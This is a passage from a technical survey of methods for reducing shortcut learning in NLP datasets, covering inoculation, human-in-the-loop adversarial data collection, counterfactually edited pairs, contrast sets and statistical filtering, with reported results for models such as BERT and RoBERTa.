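| Result of inoculation | Interpretation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score rises nearly to the original score, which does not fall | The original training data lacked such examples | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes much | This type of model has a weakness that a small dose does not fix | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
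| The original score falls | The challenge data differ systematically from the original data, perhaps through shortcuts of their own | Numerical reasoning, Adversarial SQuAD |

The NLI cases come from "stress tests" that alter MNLI examples by rule. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true". On both tests, ESIM, a pre-BERT model, needed only 100 examples to recover over 90% of its lost accuracy. Spelling errors remained difficult even for a version of ESIM that read words letter by letter.

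A model can recover quickly on a challenge set without learning the skill it is meant to test. ESIM closed the whole gap on the numerical reasoning set after training on 100 examples, but it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the hypotheses in this set contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. Three simple rules can exceed 80% accuracy. ESIM had probably learned similar rules, which then lowered its accuracy on MNLI. On Adversarial SQuAD, training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of BiDAF's gap but caused a 7% loss on ordinary SQuAD, most likely because the model had also learned a shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence.

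Even if a model does well on a challenge set after training on examples from it, it may have learned only to handle that set. For instance, it can pass the word overlap test by ignoring "and true is true", without getting any better at comparing sentences. Scores on constructions absent from the added examples, as in the HANS results of Min and colleagues, are better evidence that the model has learned something general. The added examples also need reasonably balanced labels. Every example in the antonym stress test is a contradiction, so a model could score perfectly by always giving that answer.

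Liu and colleagues intended inoculation as a diagnostic method, but *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses it to improve question-answering models, where the drop in performance on the original data was a problem. This use requires a second challenge set for evaluation, since scores on the first no longer measure performance on an unfamiliar kind of data.

### Examples written to fool a live model

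A person who can see a model's answers can look for weaknesses that nobody has written a rule for. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, organised this search in rounds:

1. Train a model on existing NLI data and connect it to the writing interface.
2. Give a crowd worker a passage and a label, and ask for a hypothesis that has this label but that the model will misclassify.
3. Show the worker the model's probability for each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones.
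4. Ask two other people to check each example that fooled the model, and a third if they disagree. Discard it if there is still no agreement.
5. Add the round's examples to the training data, including those the model got right. Reserve some of the confirmed errors for development and test sets.
6. Train a new model and start the next round.

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) has 162,865 training examples, collected in three rounds. Workers tried to write examples that fooled a model and earned a bonus for each confirmed success. The first round used BERT-large and passages from Wikipedia. The second and third used groups of RoBERTa models, with one chosen at random to answer each time so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The third also added passages from news, fiction, speech and instructions.

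The models became harder to fool. Confirmed errors fell from 18% of all examples in the first round to 8% in the second and 9% in the third, and the average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4. In the later rounds, other people confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, so without this check the process would have collected many examples in which the writer, rather than the model, was wrong.

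The table shows what the data did for RoBERTa. Guessing would give about 33% on each ANLI test set.

| Input and training data (accuracy, %) | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| Full input, SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
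| Hypothesis only, SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |

Training on ANLI greatly improves accuracy on ANLI and barely changes accuracy on SNLI and MNLI, even when the training set is no larger. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MNLI training data with an equal amount of ANLI, accuracy on the first-round ANLI development set rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, and accuracy on the older datasets stayed within 0.1 points.

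The hypothesis-only results are less encouraging, because they show that ANLI has cues of its own. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI performs no better than chance on ANLI, so the workers avoided the old cues, but the same kind of model reaches 43% to 50% once its training data include ANLI. In rounds 2 and 3, the full model beats the hypothesis-only model by less than three points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test sets, and point out that RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone still scores 86% on MNLI. The model therefore learns a good deal about the task from ANLI, but it could be learning the new cues as well.

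Results on known shortcuts were mixed. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data of SNLI, MNLI and FEVER raised accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on the numerical stress test and by four to five points on antonyms. The model gained only 0.2 points on the hard subset of SNLI, hardly changed on negation, and lost about half a point on word overlap. Workers often used numbers to fool the early models (38% of a sample of first-round examples involved numerical reasoning), so the adversarial collection mainly repaired the weaknesses that workers chose to exploit.

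### Stronger and weaker opponents

In question answering, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, examined how the choice of model affects the data. They collected questions separately with BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large in the loop, each trained on SQuAD. Workers wrote a question and marked its answer, and won if the model's answer had an F1 below 40% against theirs. They won 59% of the time against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. Each of the three datasets contains only winning questions, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for development and testing.

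Some questions that BERT got wrong depended on chance features of one training run rather than on a lasting weakness. By design, the original model had answered none of its development questions exactly right, but copies retrained on the same data with different random seeds got 19.7% of them right. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models in the loop to reduce this effect.

The next table gives F1 for RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions from each source. The SQuAD questions come from the same passages as the adversarial ones, so neither the passages nor the amount of data can explain the differences in F1 between the two. DROP was also collected with BiDAF in the loop, while NaturalQuestions was collected without a model.

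| Source of the training questions | SQuAD | Questions that fooled RoBERTa | DROP | NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no model in the loop | 82.8 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| BiDAF in the loop | 80.0 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| BERT in the loop | 75.1 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa in the loop | 72.1 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Questions that workers wrote against the weakest model were nearly as useful on the hardest test as those written against stronger models, and more useful on every other test. As the model in the loop gets stronger, the questions that fool it become less like ordinary ones, and training on them alone lowers SQuAD scores more. Mixing them with SQuAD data largely avoids this drop. When Bartolo and colleagues added the questions written against RoBERTa to the whole SQuAD training set, F1 on questions that fooled RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9, with no loss on SQuAD.

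Having a model in the annotation loop also weakened the word-matching shortcut. The longest sequence of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the set of questions that RoBERTa answered incorrectly. Part of this difference may come from the instructions in the interface, which were to avoid using words from the passage.

### A randomised comparison

These studies compare new adversarial data with older datasets that other people collected under different conditions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) instead randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. All groups saw the same Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions for each and received the same base pay. Workers who wrote against BERT-large or ELECTRA-large could double their pay by fooling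 the model with every question. The study produced over 150,000 questions and cost about $50,000.

The analysis separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, the first training set included those three. The second included three chosen at random from the same five, and the third included three from the workers who had no model. All three sets had the same number of questions about each passage, and each set for BERT had 11,330 questions in total.

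On three earlier adversarial test sets, from Beat the AI, RoBERTa trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored 6 to 10 points higher than RoBERTa trained on standard questions. The scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the correct one. On twelve other question-answering datasets, training on standard questions usually gave better results. BERT did significantly better with standard questions on nine of the twelve, and RoBERTa scored higher with them on all but DROP, which is itself adversarial.

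Averaging the published RoBERTa scores over the twelve datasets shows where the damage comes from. The original data are 23,100 questions from NaturalQuestions, which is also one of the twelve datasets.

| New training questions | Mean exact match, new questions alone | Mean exact match, with original data |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.6 |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 38.0 | 42.2 |
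| Adversarial, chosen at random | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Standard | 43.9 | 47.7 |

Most of the loss comes from keeping only the successful questions. Adding them to the original data is worse than adding nothing, but adding a random selection from the same workers is almost as good as adding standard questions. The order is the same for BERT when it is trained on the new questions alone, with means of 23.4 for successful questions, 30.2 for the random selection and 33.2 for standard questions.

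One reason is that the questions that fooled BERT are unrepresentative. In the development sets, only 50 of them began with "when", compared with 148 of the standard questions, probably because workers had noticed that BERT was good at dates. Annotation errors may be another reason, since a wrongly marked answer makes a correct model appear to fail. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, and the ANLI figures suggest how many questions can be wrongly counted as fooling the model without a full check.

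### Twenty rounds on ten passages

A single round of adversarial data collection might not be enough. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds, which was feasible because they used only ten passages. Workers wrote hypotheses that each passage either did or did not entail. One group worked without a model, a second worked against the same RoBERTa-large model throughout, and a third worked against a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and at least three other workers checked each one. About 7,000 hypotheses per group passed this check.

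For the test set, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the ten passages without a model in the loop. Non-adversarial data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its results levelled off. After twenty rounds, RoBERTa trained on data collected with an updated model in the loop reached 84.4% accuracy, making 26% fewer errors than the version trained on non-adversarial data. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a non-adversarial one, but adversarial data was still better value by the end because additional non-adversarial examples barely improved accuracy.

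Part of the advantage was specific to the model in the loop. ALBERT, a different encoder, scored 83.1% when trained on the data collected with no model in the loop, 84.6% with the fixed model and 85.8% with the updated one. The updated-model data therefore reduced ALBERT's errors by 16% relative to the non-adversarial data, compared with 26% for the model used in the loop.

The adversarial data also had somewhat weaker shortcuts. Among hypotheses that shared over 90% of their words with the passage, 47% were entailed in the updated-loop data and 54% in the non-adversarial data. A hypothesis-only model scored 69.7% on the updated-loop data and 75.4% on the non-adversarial data. But the non-adversarial data were also less balanced, so always guessing the more common label would score about 59% on them, compared with about 55% on the updated-loop data. The hypothesis-only model beat that baseline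 by about 15 points on the updated-loop data and 17 on the non-adversarial data, so twenty rounds removed little of this shortcut.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Extractive question answering | NLI with two labels |
| Rounds | 1 | 20 |
| Training examples per passage | About 3 | About 700 |
| Examples used for training | Successful ones, or a random selection | All that passed checking |
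| Share of examples checked | About 20% | All |
| Main test | Twelve other datasets | New hypotheses about the same ten passages |

The most important difference between the two studies is the test data. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on passages for which the model had already seen hundreds of hypotheses. When they tested on HANS and mismatched MNLI, where the passages were new, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy as the initial model. So neither study shows a clear advantage for adversarial collection in transfer to other datasets.

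Quantity is probably the next most important factor. With few examples, standard data gave better results in both studies, perhaps because adversarial examples are too varied and difficult to learn from in small numbers. Updating the model is not essential, since collecting data with a fixed model in the twenty-round study also gave significantly better final results than using no model. No experiment has combined twenty rounds with thousands of passages, so adversarial data might still transfer at that scale.

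The evidence favours adding adversarial examples to ordinary training data rather than replacing it. It also supports keeping the examples that failed to fool the model and checking every label. A large gain on another adversarial test set is not enough to show that the model has stopped using a shortcut.

### Language models as writers

Language models can now write adversarial examples in place of people. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes two automated procedures in which a language model rewrites a text so that it keeps its meaning but fools a target model. The rewritten texts also fool models that were not used to produce them, so they depend less on one model's quirks than the questions that stopped fooling BERT after retraining.

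Jia and Liang distinguish models that are too sensitive, which change their answer when the meaning has not changed, from models that are too stable, which keep their answer when the meaning has changed. Overlap shortcuts make a model too stable. Inverted sentences or minimal edits that change the label can correct this, but paraphrases that preserve the label address only oversensitivity.

A generator may also have learned the shortcut that its examples are supposed to remove. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) examines this risk with two copies of Llama-2-7B, both trained on MNLI, one to classify sentence pairs and the other to generate new labelled pairs. The researchers test the classifier on both MNLI and HANS, so they can detect a shortcut that grows stronger even if accuracy on MNLI holds steady.

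## Adding minimally edited pairs

Counterfactually augmented data can supply counterexamples to a shortcut without anyone identifying it. An annotator edits a training example as little as possible to change its correct label, and the model then trains on both versions. Any feature the annotator left unchanged, including an unnoticed shortcut, now occurs once with each label.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried this on two tasks. For sentiment analysis, which classifies a text as positive or negative, they took 2,500 IMDb film reviews. Two crowd workers edited each review so that the opposite label applied, with instructions to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every edit, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review. For NLI, they took 2,500 SNLI pairs and,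 for each of the two other labels, asked for one edit to the hypothesis and one to the premise that would make that label apply. Other workers checked the results, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

The training sets contain 1,707 reviews with one edit each and 1,666 sentence pairs with four edits each. In pilot studies, editing a review took about five minutes and editing an NLI sentence took about four. The whole project cost $10,778.

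### Which correlations cancel

In one review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The words "scenes", "sports" and "movie" now occur once in a negative text and once in a positive one, so within this pair they don't help predict the label. "Worst" and "3" correlate with the negative label, and "wildest" and "8" with the positive one. Three of these correlations are sound, but the one for "wildest" is doubtful because a scene can be both wild and bad.

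The same holds for any feature $f$, such as the presence of a word. Let $x_i$ be an original with label $y_i$, coded as +1 or −1, and let $\tilde{x}_i$ be its edited copy with label $-y_i$. Over $n$ such pairs, the covariance between feature and label is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, y) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\bigl(f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr)$$

Only features that the edits change contribute to the sum. Every other feature has zero covariance, whether it is a shortcut or a valid clue.

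A known shortcut can remain after minimal editing, as in one NLI example. The premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which the premise entails. All the premise words appear with both labels, as do "man" and "glasses" in the hypothesis, so none of these words helps predict the label in this pair. But "no" appears only with contradiction, the label it was already associated with in SNLI.

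Editing the premise removes hypothesis cues, because the same hypothesis then appears with different labels. Kaushik and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, on 8,300 ordinary hypotheses, and it scored 60.2% on SNLI. When they trained it on the edited pairs alone, it scored 32.4%, below the 34.7% from always guessing the most common label. Overlap shortcuts can still remain after premise edits. One worker replaced "woman" with "person" in a premise about an elderly woman in a crowd, so that it no longer entailed "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". The original premise still shares more words with the hypothesis than the edited one does.

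### Gains in sentiment analysis

The next table compares training on 3,400 ordinary reviews with training on 1,707 reviews and their edited versions. The SVM classifies reviews using only word frequencies.

| Model and training data (accuracy, %) | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, ordinary reviews | 85.1 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| SVM, pairs | 83.7 | 87.3 | 77.1 | 66.5 | 87.6 |
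| BERT, ordinary reviews | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, pairs | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

The SVM trained on ordinary reviews gave high weights to words such as "horror" and "romantic". Workers never needed to edit these words, so the words stopped predicting the label once the edited copies were in the training set.

BERT's nine-point gain on edited reviews is the weakest evidence, because the same pool of workers wrote the training and test edits. The gains of four to five points on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are more convincing, since those texts come from elsewhere. Training on the edits lowered BERT's score on the original reviews by less than two points.

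### No gain on SNLI at equal size

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues tested only on SNLI and its edited versions. BERT trained on the 8,300 original and edited examples scored 64.6% on edited premises, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary examples. On ordinary SNLI, it scored 73.5% after training on the original and edited examples and 77.8% after training on the ordinary ones.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested models trained on the same dataset out-of-distribution, on MNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited examples, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 originals alone, with 20 runs for each training set. Adding the edits to the originals helped, but not more than adding the same number of ordinary examples.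 On the negation stress test, models trained with the edits did worse than models trained on the originals alone.

One likely reason is that each edited copy repeats most of its original. The augmented set therefore has fewer distinct four-word sequences than the ordinary one (42,500 versus 60,200). Huang and colleagues also cite a similar result on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages.

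The effect of the edits also depends on the encoder. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, ran the comparison with both BERT and RoBERTa. On MNLI, BERT scored about the same with edits (60.2%) as without (59.7%), while RoBERTa scored lower with edits (70.0%) than without (73.8%). Joshi and He suggest that a stronger encoder can already learn from ordinary SNLI most of what it would learn from the edits.

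### How edits suppress valid features

Joshi and He's explanation follows from the covariance formula. Suppose the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza, and annotators always change "eating" to "drinking" to produce a contradiction. A model trained on such pairs learns to compare verbs. Nothing in these pairs trains it to use "two", although changing that word to "three" would also produce a contradiction.

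They formalise this with a linear model. Each example has valid features with mean $y\mu_r$ and shortcut features with mean $y\mu_s$, plus random noise. Least-squares training on unedited data gives weight to both. An ideal edit moves all the valid features to the mean of the opposite class and leaves the shortcut features unchanged, which reduces the shortcut features' weight to zero. If annotators edit only some of the valid features, the unedited ones also get a weight of zero.

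Partial editing can therefore be worse than none. Take the case where the noise has unit variance and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, and let $a$ be the share of the squared length of $\mu_r$ that belongs to the edited features. The error is the mean squared difference from the ideal model's output on test data where the shortcut is uninformative. Working through the definitions gives

$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with edits} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

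so editing does harm if $a$ is below one half. Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.77, which does not match this calculation. The qualitative conclusion is the same: edits have to cover much of what determines the label.

To test this on real data, they used rules to sort the SNLI edits by type. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. Each figure is a mean over five runs.

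| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: phrase replaced | Test: quantifier changed | Test: negation changed | Test: words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

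Training on replaced words raised accuracy on that type of edit and lowered it on all five others. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because that category includes many kinds of change.

The pattern was weaker on BoolQ. Training on edits that replaced words or phrases improved accuracy on every type of edit tested, so suppression is a risk but does not always occur.

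Among training sets of 1,400 examples, those with more types of edit gave higher accuracy on MNLI. With all types included, training on edited SNLI data gave higher MNLI accuracy than training on ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Above that size, new ordinary examples kept adding variety, while new edits mostly repeated the same few changes.

The edits also strengthened two old shortcuts. After the edits, a larger share of the hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions, and a larger share of the pairs with high word overlap were entailments. On MNLI examples whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, RoBERTa scored 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. This fits the drop on negation that Huang and colleagues found.

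Annotators do seem to edit words that matter. Joshi and He cite a later study by Kaushik's group in which adding noise to the edited passages hurt accuracy more than adding it elsewhere. The problem is that annotators leave other valid clues unedited. Another approach is to change how the model learns from the pairs. *PairCFR* (2024) does this with contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples with one another.

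### Contrast sets: edited pairs for testing

Edited examples are less controversial as test data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose that the people who built a dataset make small edits to examples from its test set, usually changing the label. An original and its edits form a contrast set. Gardner and colleagues recommend experts over crowd workers because experts know which abilities the dataset is supposed to test. Adversarial collection shows writers a model's answers, but Gardner and colleagues advise against this for contrast sets so that the test does not depend on one model's quirks.

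The main score is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. It penalises shortcuts heavily. When the two examples in a pair have different labels, a model that looks only at the unedited words gives both the same answer and gets one right. Its accuracy on such pairs is 50%, but its consistency is zero.

BERT's accuracy on IMDb was 93.8% on the original test examples and 84.2% on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8%. RoBERTa's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, with a consistency of 59.0%. People scored 94.3% on a sample of original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so the edits were not simply harder to read.

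Like any challenge set, a contrast set loses its value as a test once a model has trained on similar examples. A low score reveals a fault, but even a model without such training can score well and still have faults, because a few edits cover only some of the possible changes.

### Automatic editing

Software can make editing less work, but people still have to label the edits. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) generated edits with GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on pairs of similar sentences. The user can choose which words to replace and what type of edit to make, such as a negation or an insertion. Workers took a median of ten seconds to label an edit, and Wu and colleagues estimate that the method reduces total annotation effort by about 70%. The labels were necessary because 40% to 63% of the edits, depending on the task, had not changed the correct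 answer.

The training gains were modest. Adding 1,574 of these edits to 20,000 SNLI examples, instead of 1,574 ordinary examples, left accuracy on MNLI at about 86% and raised accuracy on one collection of challenge examples from 54.5% to 57.7%. In paraphrase detection, 1,911 edits raised accuracy on the QQP portion of PAWS only from 37.0% to 38.7%, so the model relied on the overlap shortcut almost as much as before. In a pilot study for both tasks, random edits had seemed no better than extra ordinary data, so the team had to target specific patterns such as prepositions.

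Newer systems use larger language models and let them retry. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text and a fine-tuned BERT classifies the result. If BERT's prediction has not changed to the target label, the language model tries again, up to five times, with feedback such as BERT's confidence or a written critique. With Llama 3.3 70B and written critiques, 99.6% of IMDb edits changed BERT's prediction, but only 68.0% of SNLI hypothesis edits and 56.6% of premise edits did.

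An edit can change a model's prediction without changing the correct label. If BERT associates "not" with contradiction, inserting a harmless "not" can count as a successful edit, and training on it with the new label would reinforce the shortcut. People are still better at noticing such cases. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares language models with human judges on 45 edits, and even the best model's estimate of how many labels had changed differed from the human one by about 23 points on average.

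The augmentation results of Wang and colleagues also differ sharply by task. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test sets when the smaller model, OLMo2-7B, made the edits. The range covers results from six kinds of feedback.

| Training data (accuracy, %) | IMDb | SNLI, hypothesis edits |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9 | 40.9 |
| Originals and human edits | 92.7 | 58.4 |
| Originals and model edits | 87.9–93.1 | 37.5–44.1 |

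On IMDb, the model's edits were about as useful as human ones. On SNLI they added almost nothing, although a baseline of 41% on a task with three labels is too weak to support firm conclusions. The sets with edits are also twice as large as the originals alone, so part of the IMDb gain may come from having more data.

### When pairs are worth their cost

Wrong labels are especially harmful in minimally edited pairs. The two texts are nearly identical, so a model can fit a wrong label only by learning a false meaning for the changed words. Small edits also tend to produce borderline cases. In one SNLI edit, "grill" became "chair", and the label for "A man is outside" changed from entailment to neutral, but a grill can be indoors too. A practical check is to have new annotators label the two halves separately, without seeing the intended labels, and to discard pairs whose halves receive the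 same label.

Before paying for more pairs, one can check for narrow editing by counting how often each type of edit occurs and how often each inserted word appears with each label. A stronger test is to leave one type of edit out of training and compare the model's accuracy on that type with the accuracy of a model trained on ordinary data.

Joshi and He cite evidence that editing an example costs about as much as writing a new one, so edited examples should be compared with the same number of new ones. By that standard, pairs are a reasonable choice for sentiment analysis with a few thousand examples, or for a new task with fewer than about 2,000. For NLI with a strong encoder and more data than that, new ordinary examples are better.

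Adding a small number of edited examples can help even when a large dataset already exists. Kaushik and colleagues added their 1,707 edited reviews to 19,000 ordinary ones, and BERT's accuracy on edited reviews rose from 88.3% to 93.9% while its accuracy on original reviews stayed at 93.2%. However, Wu and colleagues found that the benefit could disappear when there were as many edits as originals.

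A few hundred pairs for testing are nearly always worth the effort. On most of the datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited, an expert needed one to three minutes per example, so 300 examples would take 5 to 15 hours.

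## Balancing and filtering an existing training set

Adding counterexamples and editing pairs both require new text. It takes less work to remove some of a dataset's existing examples, or give some more weight, until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the examples. Some use a statistical test on single features, some use a simple model to find the easy examples, and some use groups that people defined in advance.

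### Testing single features

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test for finding the features to balance. They assume that no single word should give away the label in a language-understanding task, because meaning depends on how words combine. This is debatable for a word like "amazing" in film reviews, but few people would dispute it for NLI. The test has four steps:

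1. Count the examples that contain the feature, $n$, and the share of them that carry a given label, $\hat{p}$.
2. Determine the share $p$ to expect if the feature and the label were unrelated. With three equally common labels, it is one third.
3. Divide the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

4. Compare $z$ with a threshold that allows for the number of features tested.

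Suppose a word occurs in 300 hypotheses, and 180 of them are contradictions. The observed share is 0.6, so

$$z = \frac{0.6 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 300}} \approx 9.8$$

Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI. At a significance level of 0.01, about 280 harmless words would fail the test by chance, so they divided 0.01 by the number of words. This gives a threshold of about 5 for $z$, which the word in the example clearly exceeds.

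A word's $z$ depends on both how common the word is and how skewed its labels are. A word that appears in only 15 hypotheses, 60% of them with the same label, has a $z$ of 2.2, which is weak evidence. A word that appears in 30,000 hypotheses passes the threshold when 34.7% of them have the same label. Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset depends only on this percentage, so they missed common words with a slight skew. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest $z$ for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

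Words with a high $z$ seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues took an ALBERT model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input, leaving the other sentence empty. The model gave each label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest $z$ for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. These inputs are unnatural, so the effect in real sentences could be larger or smaller.

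There are three ways to balance the word in the example, assuming that the other two labels have 60 hypotheses each. Removing 120 contradictions at random leaves 60 of each label and discards 40% of the examples that contain the word. Weighting keeps all 300 examples, with a weight of 5/9 for each contradiction and 5/3 for each of the others, so that every label counts as 100 examples. Adding examples requires 240 new ones, 120 for each of the other two labels.

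Balancing one word can unbalance others. Discarding the 120 hypotheses also changes the label shares of the other words they contain, and removing only contradictions makes that label rarer in the whole dataset. The counts therefore need updating during balancing.

### Balancing many features with generated data

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, automated this with an algorithm called z-filtering:

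1. List features that should not reveal the label. Theirs were single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, word overlap, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT. A dummy feature that every example has keeps the labels themselves balanced.
2. Go through the dataset in batches. Before each batch, compute $z$ for every feature and label over the examples accepted so far.
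3. For each label, mark the 20 features with the highest $z$.
4. Accept an example only if it has none of the features marked for its own label.

Filtering alone kept 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training examples and lowered BERT-base's accuracy on the ordinary test set from 90.5% to 84.9%. Accuracy on the hard subset hardly changed, from 80.3% to 80.5%. The gap between the two scores shrank from 10 points to 4, which suggests that the model relied less on hypothesis cues, but it also became worse at the task.

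Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the lost data with generated examples. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order, and trained it to make hypotheses less likely after a wrong label. They then used RoBERTa-large, trained on the original dataset, to discard every generated example whose label it gave a probability of 0.95 or less. BERT trained only on 549,000 generated examples scored 75.4% on SNLI without this filtering and 88.6% with it. However, a filtering model trained on the original data may also discard good counterexamples, because it is likely to be less confident when a shortcut points to the wrong label.

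The generator had learned the shortcuts too, and z-filtering rejected about 85% of its SNLI output. The team trained it further on examples that z-filtering had accepted, and against the words that had caused rejections. They then built several balanced datasets, two of which appear in the table. One keeps the whole original dataset and adds generated examples that pass the filter. The other filters the original data first. These datasets are 1.7 to 2.1 times the size of the original. The table's scores are for BERT-base, and its last two columns are for training on MNLI.

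| Training data (accuracy, %) | SNLI | SNLI hard | MNLI matched | MNLI matched, hard | HANS | Mean of seven adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 | 71.2 |
| Original, plus generated | 90.7 | 81.8 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 74.3 |
| Filtered original, plus generated | 88.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 67.7 | 75.4 |

Filtering the original data lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.4 points on SNLI and 0.7 on MNLI, but somewhat improves scores on the other tests. Keeping the original data avoids this drop in accuracy.

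The HANS gain of 13 points probably overstates the benefit. The untreated model scored 54.4%, which is at the bottom of the published range, and the gain would be about 6 points compared with the more usual 62%. There are also no separate scores for entailed and non-entailed examples. The seven adversarial tests include HANS and a hypothesis-only test, so their mean is not independent evidence. The gain was less than one point on the stress tests for word overlap, negation, length and spelling.

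Extra data explains only part of the improvement. When Wu and colleagues cut the filtered and extended SNLI set to the size of the original, BERT still scored 82.4% on the hard subset. Enlarging SNLI to 1.14 million examples with unfiltered output from the first generator gave only 80.9%. Output from the retrained generator raised accuracy to 81.5%, and z-filtering that output raised it to 81.8%, which is 1.4 points above the score with the original set. About 0.5 points of that gain came from the extra data, 0.6 from retraining the generator and 0.3 from z-filtering. These differences are small given that scores varied between runs by up to half a point.

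The final dataset was much better balanced, but not completely balanced. The strongest cue in SNLI, the prediction of the hypothesis-only model, had a $z$ above 400 for every label. In the dataset that included a filtered version of the original, the highest $z$ for any feature was about 17, still above the threshold of 5. Training the generator took about 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and generating the examples took about 35 more, for each dataset.

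### Filtering with a model

A list of features cannot include a shortcut that nobody has thought of. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", needs no list. It removes the examples that a simple classifier can predict from an encoder's vectors. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced the algorithm, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to NLI:

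1. Fine-tune an encoder on a small random part of the dataset, about 10%, and set that part aside for good.
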